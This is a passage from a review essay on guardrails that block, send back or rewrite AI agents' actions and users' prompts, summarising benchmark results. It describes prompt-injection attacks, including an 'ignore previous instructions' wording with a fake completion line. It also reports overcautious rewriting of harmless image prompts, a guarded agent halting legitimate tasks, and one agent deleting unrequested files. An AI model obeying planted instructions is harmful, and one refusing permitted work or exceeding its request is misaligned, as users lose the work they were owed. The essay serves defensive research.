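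More accurate flagging can also let an agent complete more harmless tasks, even if the response to a flag stays the same. Zheng and colleagues trained their guard to balance its errors on safe and unsafe actions. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of planted instructions, this raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 85.3 to 90.7 percent, while attack success rose from 0.9 to 1.2 percent. The same guard did less well on AgentHarm, where the task completion rate fell from 70.9 percent without a guard to 52.8 percent with it. They write that a deployed version would still need policies for revising blocked actions, among other things.

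*ToolSafe* compared revision with systems that abort the run when they detect a risk. TS-Guard checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the action is safe. The agent then receives feedback based on these checks. Aborting reduced task completion, whereas feedback improved both task completion and safety.

The full ToolSafe system fared worse when Sun and colleagues tested it. Attack success was low, but task success was only 15.96 percent with Qwen3-32B and 10.18 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To explain the low task success, Sun and colleagues point to the generic wording of ToolSafe's feedback, such as "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls". ToolSafe also requires agents to write their tool calls as plain text in a fixed format, and GPT-5.1 departed from that format so often that they left it out of the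 ToolSafe results. The other agents may have made the same mistake less often, which could also have lowered their task success.

In Tri-Guard's training data, every run compromised by a planted instruction was labeled "update" and every harmful user request was labeled "refuse", so Tri-Guard may have learned to recognize types of attack rather than judge whether a plan can be repaired. Sun and colleagues found no shared run of ten or more words between the training data and the test material, so it had not simply memorized the test. Its results were also similar across five attack wordings. But the labels don't cover risks like the shop owner's undefined "old", which involve neither an attacker nor a harmful goal.

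### When the planted text is in the user's own message

Sun and colleagues also planted instructions in the user's message. They regard this as a stress test, because attackers can rarely edit what a user types. But the shop owner could accidentally include such instructions by pasting a customer's email into a request without reading it closely.

This case is harder because the history no longer shows who wrote what. Tri-Guard can rule out the user as the source of an instruction in a tool result, but when the instruction is in the user's message, it has to identify which words are the user's own.

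Average attack success fell from 79.94 to 13.04 percent, and task success rose from 15.38 to 64.52 percent. The untrained base model kept attack success at 5.56 percent, so training weakened protection against attacks more here than with tool results.

The two attack wordings in the main tests also gave different results. Both tell the agent to ignore its previous instructions, but one first adds a line claiming that the task is complete. Averaged over the published figures for the four agents, Tri-Guard let 6.5 percent of attacks succeed with that line and 19.6 percent without it. In tool results, the two wordings were nearly equal, at 7.6 and 8.0 percent. A plausible explanation is that the fake completion line separates the user's words from the attacker's, and that without it the planted text reads more like a user who has changed their mind.

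A user might change their mind partway through a request and write "delete the old records, actually ignore that, just send me a list". A guard trained to distrust phrases like "ignore that" could steer the agent back to the deletion. The tests contain no cases like this, so they don't show how often Tri-Guard would overrule a real correction.

### Does the explanation matter?

Sending a plan back might help simply because the agent has to try again, regardless of what the guard wrote. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this with JevAct, a checking system for customer service agents that must follow company policy. The danger is the agent's own mistakes, such as cancelling a booking against the rules or giving up on a customer too early.

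Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into yes-or-no questions and short programs that check facts such as dates and amounts. When an agent proposes a change to a customer's account, the programs check the records and a separate model answers the questions. If something fails, JevAct discards the proposal and returns a list of the problems. The agent gets two chances to revise, or one if it was about to give up on the customer. After that, JevAct lets the next proposal through without a check, whereas TRIAD ends the run. Letting the proposal through avoids stalling a customer, but it would be a poor way to stop an attacker, who would only need an agent that kept making the same mistake.

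The experiments compared agents that had flagged plans sent back for revision with the same agents running unchecked. They did not compare revision with blocking. On simulated telecom support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5 to 80.7 percent, and the newer Opus 5.5 rose from 74.6 to 82.5 percent. On airline tasks, four agents improved on this measure and two got worse.

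To see whether the content of the checks mattered, the researchers also flagged every proposed account change once, even correct ones. For GPT-4.1 on airline tasks, this raised the rate of solving a task in all three attempts only from 26 to 28 percent, compared with 40 percent for the real checks. But for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the blanket flags raised the rate from 32 to 42 percent, as much as the real checks did. Flagging proposals at random worked equally well for that agent, so for some agents most of the benefit comes from a second try at the proposal.

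TRIAD's tests had no control condition in which the guard still decided whether an action ran but gave the agent no explanation, policy information or suggested alternative. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes such a condition, which would suit TRIAD.

JevAct's gains also depended on which model played the customer. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, and the telecom improvement disappeared when gpt-oss-120b replaced it. Even perfect policy checks would have missed many errors. In a sample of 101 incorrect account changes, 42 violated none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the company's policy and not what the customer had asked for.

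### How many revisions to allow

*IntentGuard*, by Cong, Qiao and colleagues, addresses the user's request more directly by storing its exact words and comparing every plan with them. The system's plan gate rejects a plan with clearly malicious intent. If a plan has drifted from the user's task, the gate returns it with a one-sentence reason. A second gate checks individual tools and combinations of tools, and can also send the plan back.

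On Agent Security Bench with GPT-4o as the agent, IntentGuard reduced attack success from 71.45 to 6.15 percent and raised task success from 17.30 to 58.33 percent. The closest baseline to blocking was Llama Guard 3, with 8.57 percent attack success and 41.63 percent task success. But the two systems differ in both how they detect risks and how they respond, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Cong and colleagues switched off each gate and each filter in turn, but they did not test the filters without the rewriting.

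They did vary the number of rewrites allowed. The results below are for an attack that combines several techniques.

| Maximum rewrites | Attack success (percent) | Task success (percent) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 49.75 | 13.44 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 55.75 | 15.54 |
| 3 | 5.50 | 51.25 | 16.80 |
| 4 | 6.52 | 50.13 | 17.16 |

Task success peaked at two rewrites, while attack success crept up with each extra one. One reason could be that every new plan gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. If a guard misses a bad plan with probability $m$, and a compromised agent proposes $n$ bad plans in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is

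$$1 - (1 - m)^{n}$$

assuming the errors are independent. With $m$ at 5 percent, a single bad plan has a 5 percent chance and four have about 19 percent between them. The measured increase is much smaller, probably because most agents correct themselves after the first objection, as they did in TRIAD. Both sets of results favour a limit of two or three.

### A direct test against blocking

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison with blocking, although the system it tested does not return anything to the agent. A language model sold goods to 50 simulated buyers, who tried to extract private data, push the price too low or waste the seller's time. The control layer checked each of the seller's messages against fixed rules, including a minimum price of 90 and a maximum of 120. When it rejected a message, it could block it or substitute a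 version computed by a fixed rule. For example, it raised any price below the minimum to the minimum.

With Alibaba's Qwen-plus as the seller and no controls, 94 percent of negotiations included a violation. Blocking and substitution both reduced that to zero, but only 60 percent of negotiations ended in a valid deal with blocking, compared with 94 percent with substitution. The average negotiation took 8.54 rounds with blocking and 3.08 with substitution.

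Only the response to a rejected message changed, so this is good evidence that replacing the message saves work. The result of zero violations is less impressive, because the test looked for violations of the same rules that the layer enforced. The setting also suits substitution unusually well because the seller's limits are numbers, so the layer can compute an acceptable price without guessing what anyone meant.

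Shi and colleagues then compared their control layer with ToolGuard, which turns company policies into code that checks an agent's actions. They had ToolGuard return each rejected message to the selling model for one revision. Neither system let a violation through. ToolGuard reached valid deals in 92 percent of negotiations and the control layer in 88 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 74 of the model's 120 revisions passed the second check, whereas all 75 of the control layer's computed replacements passed. ToolGuard still did about as well overall because a failed revision didn't end the conversation.

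The blocking-only result comes from a separate run with the same buyers, so the comparison between 92 and 60 percent is only rough. It still suggests that, for simple numerical rules, replacing the rejected message matters more than who writes the replacement.

### When the guard misses the risk

Revision can only help with a plan that the guard has flagged. *OSGuard* shows how much this matters when no attacker is involved. Each of its 45 tasks gives the agent an ordinary instruction on a working computer desktop that contains a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that should stay. Deleting everything would be quicker and would technically do what the user asked.

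When the guard blocked an action, it gave the agent a brief reason and allowed two retries before ending the run. The agent completed 62.2 percent of the tasks safely both with and without the guard. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8 to 33.3 percent with the guard, a difference of two tasks. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that would have succeeded. The experiment did not test a guard that blocked without giving a reason, but with so few interventions that comparison would have shown little.

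The guard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had judged 79.9 percent of individual actions correctly in a separate test. It judged 50 percent correctly when the actions came from tasks with traps. A planted order to open a stranger's file looks out of place in a merger review, but deleting browser history looks normal when the user has asked for it.

An agent may also give up after a flag even though it could continue. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, and three reviewers examined 300 of its runs. In 55 of them, the agent could have finished harmless work but did not because of the intervention. The paper identifies the main remaining problem as how to continue safely after a guardrail triggers.

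Robot tests offer weaker evidence for replanning. Wang and colleagues found that the RoboGuard guard missed 82.05 percent of attacks at first, yet only 23.85 percent ended in physical harm. They credit its replanning step for the difference, but part of the gap is probably due to robots failing to carry out the instruction, as with Llama Guard in the same tests.

### What simulated tools cannot show

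Revision shows its largest gains on Agent Security Bench, which has a lenient standard for completing a task. In one of TRIAD's published runs, a user asks for a wind tunnel test of a new aircraft design. The agent calls a flight simulator and then a system analyzer without giving either any information about the aircraft. Each returns a stock success message, and the benchmark marks the task as complete, though a real engineer would have received nothing useful. The task success rates show that agents went back to roughly the right tools after an objection, but they barely measure the quality of the work.

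TRIAD's feedback may also have improved its scores. The message includes the guard's analysis, a list of the tools the agent has already used, and a suggestion that the next step might need a different tool. This suggestion is useful in the benchmark because a typical task needs two tools.

The agents in these tests were instructed not to ask the user follow-up questions, so the experiment could not compare asking with revising the plan. In practice, asking would often be the sensible response to an unclear request.

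The attacks were also limited, since they used fixed wordings and did not adapt to the guard. Tri-Guard reads the full history, including planted text, so an attacker who knew about the guard could write text aimed at both it and the agent. Chrome's critic is less exposed to this because it sees no unfiltered web content.

These benchmarks also can't show whether a user would accept the revised plan. Cong and colleagues describe a case where the user asks the agent to free up disk space by deleting all the logs in a system folder. IntentGuard prohibits the deletion, and the agent's new plan clears the user's cache folder instead. Both gates approve the new plan, even though IntentGuard had kept the user's exact words for comparison, and the paper counts the task as completed successfully in line with the original intent. The agent freed some disk space, but it deleted files the user hadn't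 named and left all the logs in place.

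## Experiments in which the overseer writes the replacement

When an oversight layer writes the replacement, the agent doesn't have to interpret an objection, but the layer needs enough information about the task to write something useful. Researchers have tested layers that replace an agent's thoughts, a user's request or a pending action. Rewriting thoughts and requests made the results much safer, and replacing a single action let many runs that were about to fail succeed. Whether users still got what they wanted is less clear, because most tests estimated this with automatic scores.

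### Correcting the agent's thoughts

Thought-Aligner is a small language model that edits an agent's written thoughts before the agent acts on them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, describe a loop that runs at every step. The agent writes a thought $T_i$ and proposes an action. Thought-Aligner reads the user's instruction $I$, the earlier thoughts and tool results $h_{i-1}$, and the new thought, then writes its own version. The agent chooses its action again, starting from that version:

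$$T_i^{\text{safe}} = \pi_\phi(I, h_{i-1}, T_i)$$

$$A_i' = \pi_\theta(\text{instruction and history}, T_i^{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is Thought-Aligner, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's own model and $A_i'$ is the new action. For example, the shop owner's agent might think, "Customers with no order since 2022 are old, so I will delete them." A corrected thought might be, "Deletion is permanent and 'old' is undefined, so I will list the matching records first." The agent would then run a query instead of a delete command.

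Thought-Aligner's corrected thought replaces the original in the agent's history, so the agent later reads it as its own. An agent supervised by TRIAD sees the guard's objection and can take it into account at later steps. Thought-Aligner doesn't check the new action before it runs, so the method depends on the agent doing what the corrected thought implies.

Thought-Aligner has no separate detector, so it processes every thought and has to learn to return the safe ones unchanged. To train it, Jiang and colleagues had four large models write more than 20,000 instructions with harmless aims but at least one vague detail, such as an unspecified account. The same models simulated agents carrying out the instructions, labelled each thought safe or unsafe and suggested corrections, which human reviewers checked. This produced about 33,000 safe thoughts, each paired with an identical copy, and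 41,000 unsafe thoughts, each paired with a minimal correction. Training began with the identical pairs and then moved on to the corrections. In one test, 97.2 percent of runs were rated safe after this two-stage training, compared with 85.4 percent when the two sets were mixed in a single stage.

Jiang and colleagues report that the larger version identified unsafe thoughts with 96.3 percent precision, and they take this as a sign that it rarely changes safe ones. But by their description, the validation set contained only unsafe thoughts, so the result doesn't measure how often the larger version changes safe ones.

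### Safety and helpfulness together

The main test used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Many of the tasks are harmless requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. A language model also rates each run for safety and for how well the agent did what the user asked. Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both to simulate the tools and to rate the runs.

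The table compares the larger, seven-billion-parameter version of Thought-Aligner with two other safeguards. GuardAgent ends a task when it detects a risk, and Athena uses a language model as a critic. Each cell gives the percentage of runs rated safe, then the percentage rated helpful.

| Agent | No guard | GuardAgent | Athena | Thought-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1 / 24.3 | 84.7 / 16.0 | 80.6 / 38.2 | 95.2 / 18.8 |
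| o3 | 69.4 / 3.4 | 96.2 / 9.0 | 95.1 / 26.0 | 97.9 / 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8 / 35.4 | 84.7 / 22.2 | 76.4 / 48.6 | 95.1 / 44.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.7 / 37.5 | 70.8 / 39.6 | 56.3 / 22.2 | 95.1 / 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 / 31.9 | 80.6 / 14.6 | 67.4 / 37.5 | 92.2 / 37.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4 / 36.1 | 69.4 / 23.6 | 56.3 / 31.3 | 93.1 / 39.6 |
| Average | 54.9 / 28.1 | 81.1 / 20.8 | 72.0 / 34.0 | 94.8 / 33.0 |

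Thought-Aligner made all six agents much safer and all but GPT-4.1 more helpful. It beat GuardAgent on both measures with every agent, which supports substitution over blocking, although the two systems also differ in how they detect risks. Athena was about as helpful as Thought-Aligner on average but much less safe.

Thought-Aligner's headline result is a helpfulness gain of about 5 percent over the average of five alternatives (four other safeguards and the agent with no guard). The average gain over the unguarded agent alone is also about five points, but o3 accounts for an unusually large share of it. Jiang and colleagues ran o3 through a Microsoft service whose own filters cut some runs short, which made some of the comparison results look safer and less helpful than they otherwise would have.

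Most runs were still not helpful. With GPT-4.1 and Thought-Aligner, 95.2 percent were safe and 18.8 percent were helpful, so at least three-quarters were safe but not helpful.

The helpfulness figures also vary between parts of the paper. With Llama as the agent, Thought-Aligner's helpfulness is 39.6 percent in the main results but 59.7 percent in a comparison with large untrained models doing the same correcting job. The safety figure is 93.1 percent in both places. Claude Sonnet 4, used as an untrained corrector, scored 52.8 percent for helpfulness and 72.9 percent for safety, so whether Thought-Aligner was more helpful than Claude depends on which of its helpfulness figures is right.

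The results were worse on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. With DeepSeek-V3, Thought-Aligner raised the share of attacks that failed from 67.0 to 97.1 percent, but task completion fell from 64.6 to 34.4 percent. With Llama, task completion fell from 77.7 to 31.6 percent. When Llama was instead prompted to reflect on its own thoughts and actions, attacks failed nearly as often (92.7 percent, against 93.0 percent with Thought-Aligner) and task completion was higher, at 46.9 percent.

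Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger intervention may make agents more conservative. For example, a cautious thought could lead an agent to stop when it only needed to ignore the planted text and carry on. On InjecAgent, another test with planted instructions, helpfulness fell much less, by six or seven points. Correcting an agent's thoughts can therefore keep it from completing a legitimate request.

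Speed is an advantage over TRIAD. The larger version takes 0.11 seconds to correct a thought, although this appears to leave out the time the agent needs to choose its action again.

### Rewriting a request for an image

Image generators are convenient for studying changes to the user's own words because the whole request is usually one short prompt, and a user whose prompt is blocked typically gets a refusal or a black image.

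Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, built a system called VALOR that checks the prompt, rewrites it if necessary and then checks the image. It looks for risky prompts in three ways:

- It compares the prompt with a list of more than 150 blocked words.
- It turns the prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and flags it if it is close to a known unsafe phrase.
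- It flags a prompt that is close to both a sensitive place, such as a parliament or memorial, and an act that might be inappropriate there.

VALOR also parses the grammar to find words such as "forbidden" applied to something unsafe. Image generators handle negation badly, so "naked running is forbidden" may produce a picture of naked running.

A language model then rewrites the prompt, using instructions that depend on the problem. If the prompt is sexual or violent, the model removes the unsafe elements and may use metaphors or abstract symbols instead. If the prompt describes behavior that doesn't suit the place, the model substitutes a different setting or more respectful behavior. If the prompt describes a prohibition, the model turns it into a request for a warning sign.

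VALOR uses the rewritten prompt only if it passes another check. It then generates an image and checks that too. If the image fails, VALOR adds a phrase asking for a safe, respectful illustration and generates one more image. The published procedure records whether this last image is safe but returns it either way.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on I2P, a collection of real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. For the sexual prompts, VALOR raised the share of safe images from 67.9 to 92.7 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator released without built-in safety measures. A separate breakdown of the results gives 100 percent for the same category, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the improvement is large in both. Under four kinds of attack designed to get past filters, at least 99.3 percent of images were safe with VALOR, compared with 33.6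 to 64.1 percent without it. The rewriting added about 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

When classifying places and behavior, one configuration of VALOR wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of acceptable prompts and missed 11.2 percent of unacceptable ones. The published word lists suggest that some users would be affected more than others. The blocked words include "baby", "knife", "recipes" and "tutorial", so a request for a baby asleep beside a cat would go to the rewriter. The list of inappropriate acts includes parody, mockery and satirical performance, and the list of sensitive places includes parliaments, Tiananmen Square and "portrait of the leader". A political cartoonist could therefore ask for a parody set in a parliament and receive something respectful, which would count as a successful correction under VALOR.

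### Using the image to decide whether to rewrite

A system that reads only the prompt can miss a harmless-looking prompt that produces a harmful image, or needlessly rewrite one that would have produced a safe image. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, try to avoid both mistakes by first generating an image from the user's original prompt. A model that can read text and images then compares the image with that prompt. It either keeps the image or writes a new prompt, and the cycle repeats up to a set limit.

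During training, the model earns a reward that combines the safety of an image $x$ with its similarity to the original prompt $p_0$:

$$R(p_0, x) = S_{\text{safe}}(x) + \beta\, S_{\text{align}}(p_0, x)$$

The weight $\beta$ determines how much similarity counts. The model also receives a small bonus for keeping an image, so it should rewrite only when doing so would raise the expected reward by more than the bonus.

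Jeon and colleagues tested versions with three billion and seven billion parameters. Automated classifiers flagged 49 percent of the images generated without rewriting as unsafe. The similarity scores come from BLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text.

| Refiner | Maximum rewrites | Unsafe images (percent) | Similarity to prompt | Prompts for which it kept an image (percent) |
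|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1 | 18 | 0.2329 | 7.9 |
| 3 billion | 2 | 15 | 0.2190 | 12.2 |
| 3 billion | 3 | 13 | 0.2122 | 14.8 |
| 7 billion | 1 | 19 | 0.2446 | 36.8 |
| 7 billion | 2 | 17 | 0.2396 | 78.4 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 16 | 0.2385 | 89.0 |

Allowing more rewrites made the images safer but moved them further from the original prompt. The smaller model rewrote far too often. The classifiers found about half of the original images acceptable, but the model kept only 7.9 percent of them, so by the classifiers' standard it must have rewritten at least four in ten prompts unnecessarily. This is the rewriting equivalent of over-refusal, but counting refusals would not reveal it because every user still receives an image. The larger model's images were similarly safe and matched the prompt more closely, and it made fewer unnecessary changes.

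Some of this caution may come from the training data. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the training examples and told it to be "extremely conservative", with no tolerance for questionable content.

### Deleting words instead of rewriting them

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) edits prompts by deleting words, without a language model writing anything new. The researchers found that harmful and harmless prompts differ in the numerical representation that an image generator produces at the end of a prompt, and they trained a small classifier on this representation. If the classifier flags a prompt, SafeGuider tries deleting different combinations of words until the remainder scores as safe and stays reasonably close to the original in meaning.

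In enforcement theory terms, SafeGuider can suppress but not insert. It can delete "naked", for example, but can't add "wearing a coat" or turn a prohibition into a warning sign as VALOR does.

Qi and colleagues also tested the classifier with simple blocking, which allows an unusually direct comparison with rewriting because only the response to a flagged prompt changed. With blocking, only the 5.48 percent of I2P's sexual prompts that the classifier missed produced images. With word deletion, every prompt produced an image, and SafeGuider removed 83.33 percent of the explicit content that a nudity detector would otherwise have found. The first figure counts prompts and the second counts detected nudity, so they don't show exactly how much explicit content came with the extra images. But about a sixth of the explicit content remained, which suggests that a service with a strict rule against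 nudity would need to check the images as well.

### Replacing one irreversible action

The research on thoughts and prompts aims to prevent harm, whereas *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied honest mistakes by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. The agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock under fairly complicated company policies. A supervisor model watched each run and saw every irreversible action before it happened. It could allow the action or replace it with one of its own, but it could replace only one action per run and had no information about whether the run would succeed.

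To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis restored the simulated shop to its state just before the intervention. They carried out the supervisor's action $a'$ and let the original agent finish the job five times. They then did the same with the agent's own action $a_t$, since an agent might recover from a mistake without help. The score is the difference in success rates:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(a_t)$$

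$Y_j$ is 1 if the job ends correctly and 0 otherwise. The software discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement action, so the supervisor couldn't use that text to advise the agent.

The test mixed 62 runs that were heading for failure with 25 that were heading for success. The effects below are average changes in the success rate, in percentage points.

| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Effect on failing runs | Interventions in 25 succeeding runs | Effect on succeeding runs |
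|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | 0.0 |

The supervisors rescued a large share of the failing runs and did no net damage to the others. These results are averages, not counts of runs, so a change of zero could include one run that improved and another that got worse. When a supervisor intervened needlessly, it usually replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent still finished the job.

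There are two reasons to expect more damage in practice. Canale and Soulis kept only failing runs in which the agent rarely recovered by itself and succeeding runs in which it nearly always finished. This made the scores more reliable but removed the borderline cases, where a needless change might do the most harm. Failures were also unusually common, at 62 of 87 runs. If only ten runs in a hundred were failing, then at the rates in the table, GPT-6 Luna would step in on all ten and on about 29 of the 90 good runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash would interrupt about seven of the good runs.

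A bad replacement can cause a run to fail when it might have recovered. Canale and Soulis give an example from a second version of the test, in which the models saw a complete failed run and chose one action to change. The agent had sent a customer a faulty email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts with each replacement. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored highest as a live supervisor, instead changed a refund of €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with its original refund.

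The kind of replacement may matter too. In the live test, 81 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or record, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. This is gentler than other substitutions because it leaves the decision to the agent and changes nothing that would need undoing. But GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest effect on failing runs. It tended to intervene early, and Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can read the right document and still repeat its mistake later.

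The experiment didn't include a supervisor that could only block, or one that could explain its objection. It shows that a well-chosen replacement helps, but not whether it helps more than sending the action back.

### How the tests score intent

ReplayRCA has the strictest measure of whether the work got done. A program compares the shop's final records with the correct ones, down to the cent for each refund. This is possible because company policy gives every task a single right answer. "Clear out the old customer records" and most requests to an image generator have no single right answer, so the other experiments had to rely on estimates of what the user wanted.

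For Thought-Aligner, the estimate comes from DeepSeek-V3's helpfulness ratings. DeepSeek-V3 can judge whether an agent followed the instruction, but it has no more information than the agent about what a vague instruction meant. If Thought-Aligner interpreted "old" plausibly but wrongly, the run could still get a good score.

The image researchers relied mainly on similarity. A common measure, the CLIP score, converts an image $x$ and a text $c$ into numerical representations, $E_x$ and $E_c$, and compares them:

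$$\text{CLIP}(x, c) = \max(100 \cos(E_x, E_c),\ 0)$$

The score depends on which text the images are compared with. Jeon and colleagues trained their system with the user's original prompt, which is the right choice for measuring intent. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether they used the original prompt or VALOR's version. On I2P's sexual prompts, VALOR's images scored 27.69, slightly above the unprotected generator's 26.70. It would be odd for images made from altered prompts to match the original words better than images made from those words, so the comparison may have used the rewritten prompts. In that case, the score would measure only how well the generator followed VALOR's instructions.

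Zhao and colleagues also report LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, and treat lower scores as better. They compare each image made with VALOR to the one the generator produced without it. For an unsafe prompt, the image made without VALOR may contain what VALOR is supposed to remove, so a very low score could mean the rewriting failed.

Qi and colleagues report similarity scores only for harmless prompts. On one set, SafeGuider and the unprotected generator both had a CLIP score of 28.41, but SafeGuider had flagged only 0.15 percent of the prompts, so nearly all the images came from unchanged text. These results are good evidence that SafeGuider leaves harmless requests alone, but they don't show whether a shortened prompt still reflects what the user wanted.

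The evidence on safety is stronger because a classifier can check an image for nudity or violence without information about who asked for it or why. Jeon and colleagues used the same classifier to train and test their system, which could inflate the results, but they also tested it with a different one.

A similarity score depends on how many of a prompt's elements the image keeps, so even a perfect score would not measure how those elements relate to each other. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples of an unacceptable prompt has two women pole dancing in Congress. A rewrite that kept the women, the building and the dancing but made the dance respectful would score well. It would also remove the clash between the dance and the setting, which for a satirist was probably the point.

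Users who type the same words may also want different things. Qi and colleagues defend rewriting partly by arguing that many unsafe prompts are careless rather than malicious. Someone who used a suggestive phrase by accident would probably be happy with a clothed figure, while an art student who wanted a nude study would not. SafeGuider would give them both the same edited prompt, and only asking them would show which one got what they wanted.

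## Experiments with people on hidden rewriting and refusal

Experiments with people can show whether someone with a specific goal gets closer to it when a system changes their words. In the largest such experiment, hidden rewriting removed more than half the benefit of a better image generator. Other studies found that people much prefer partial help to a refusal, but these studies measured how much people liked a response, not whether they would have agreed to a changed task.

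### Copying an image while GPT-4 changes the prompt

Most tests of rewriting have to estimate what the user wanted. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this problem by giving each participant a picture to copy. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people in the United States through the paid-study website Prolific and kept the 1,893 who completed the task properly.

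Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as a masked woman holding a basket of groceries. They had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts that would make an image generator reproduce it. Everyone received $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth received another $8.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three OpenAI systems:

- DALL-E 2, an older image generator.
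- DALL-E 3 with its default setup, in which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before the generator receives it, usually adding detail.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone.

Participants didn't know which system they were using or that anything might change their words.

To score a prompt, Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from it and used CLIP to compare each one with the target image the participant was trying to make. A second measure, designed to match human judgments of similarity more closely, gave consistent results.

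DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users when prompts were left unchanged, but only 0.0069 higher when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts. Rewriting removed 58 percent of the better model's benefit (95 percent confidence interval, 40 to 76 percent). The full benefit was fairly small, at about 0.19 standard deviations, so the loss from rewriting was roughly 0.11 standard deviations.

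### How a hidden rewriter interferes with learning

People learn to use an image generator by changing their words and seeing how the images change. DALL-E 3 users whose prompts were not rewritten wrote prompts 24 percent longer than DALL-E 2 users did, and the gap grew with each attempt. They were also more likely to build on their previous prompt. The extra words seem to have been useful description, because the share of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups.

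To find out how much this learning was worth, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. Let $Q(m, p)$ be the average score when model $m$ runs prompts written by people who were using model $p$. The total gain then splits into two parts:

$$Q(3,3) - Q(2,2) = \underbrace{[Q(3,2) - Q(2,2)]}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{[Q(3,3) - Q(3,2)]}_{\text{better prompts}}$$

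The better model accounted for 0.0084 of the gain and the better prompts for 0.0079, so about half came from what people had learned. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not significantly improve results on DALL-E 2, which suggests that people had learned what their particular model could do.

A hidden rewriter makes this kind of learning harder. Suppose a participant is copying an abstract painting, adds "only a little red splatter" to the prompt and gets an image covered in red. The participant would conclude that the phrase doesn't work on the generator, which would be wrong if GPT-4 had expanded it into a sentence about vivid splashes of color. They also can't remove a detail that GPT-4 added, because they can't see where it came from.

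The scores are consistent with this explanation. People with hidden rewriting scored 0.0069 higher than DALL-E 2 users. When DALL-E 3 ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts, those prompts gained slightly more, 0.0084, so people with hidden rewriting did no better than people who had practiced on DALL-E 2.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from disrupted learning. Jahani and colleagues read some of the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Such changes would spoil an image even if the participant had learned as much as everyone else. Running the rewriting group's original prompts on DALL-E 3 unchanged would separate the two effects, but the replay covered only the other two groups.

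### What the image experiment leaves open

GPT-4's rewriting was meant to improve images in general, and nobody had adapted it to copying. Almost any added detail makes the result worse when someone has an exact target, though someone with only a rough idea for a birthday card might welcome it. A rewriter given information about the task would probably have done less damage. A newer model might have too, since DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 are both old now.

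On the other hand, 58 percent may understate the loss from rewriting compared with no rewriting at all. In the group meant to have no rewriting, GPT-4 was instructed to leave prompts alone but still changed 59 percent of them. Those changes were much lighter, so the experiment in effect compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting.

None of the rewriting was for safety either. A safety layer such as VALOR rewrites only the prompts it flags, so most users would usually see the effect of their own words, which should do less harm to learning overall. But an occasional hidden change might be harder to recognize than a constant one, especially for users whose interests often trigger the filter.

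### Rewrites that improved the answer

Rewriting looks better when the user's prompt was unclear. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, for answers that seemed to leave the user dissatisfied. They then went back to the prompt that had produced each answer. A language model read the conversation up to that point, listed any assumptions it needed to make about the user's goal, and wrote a clearer prompt. A chatbot answered the new prompt, and GPT-4o judged whether the new answer was better than the original.

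When GPT-4o also did the rewriting and answering, the new answer won in 79.6 percent of cases. It won in 83.0 percent of cases when the conversation had at least five turns and 78.3 percent when it was shorter. This makes sense because a longer conversation contains more information about what the user is trying to do.

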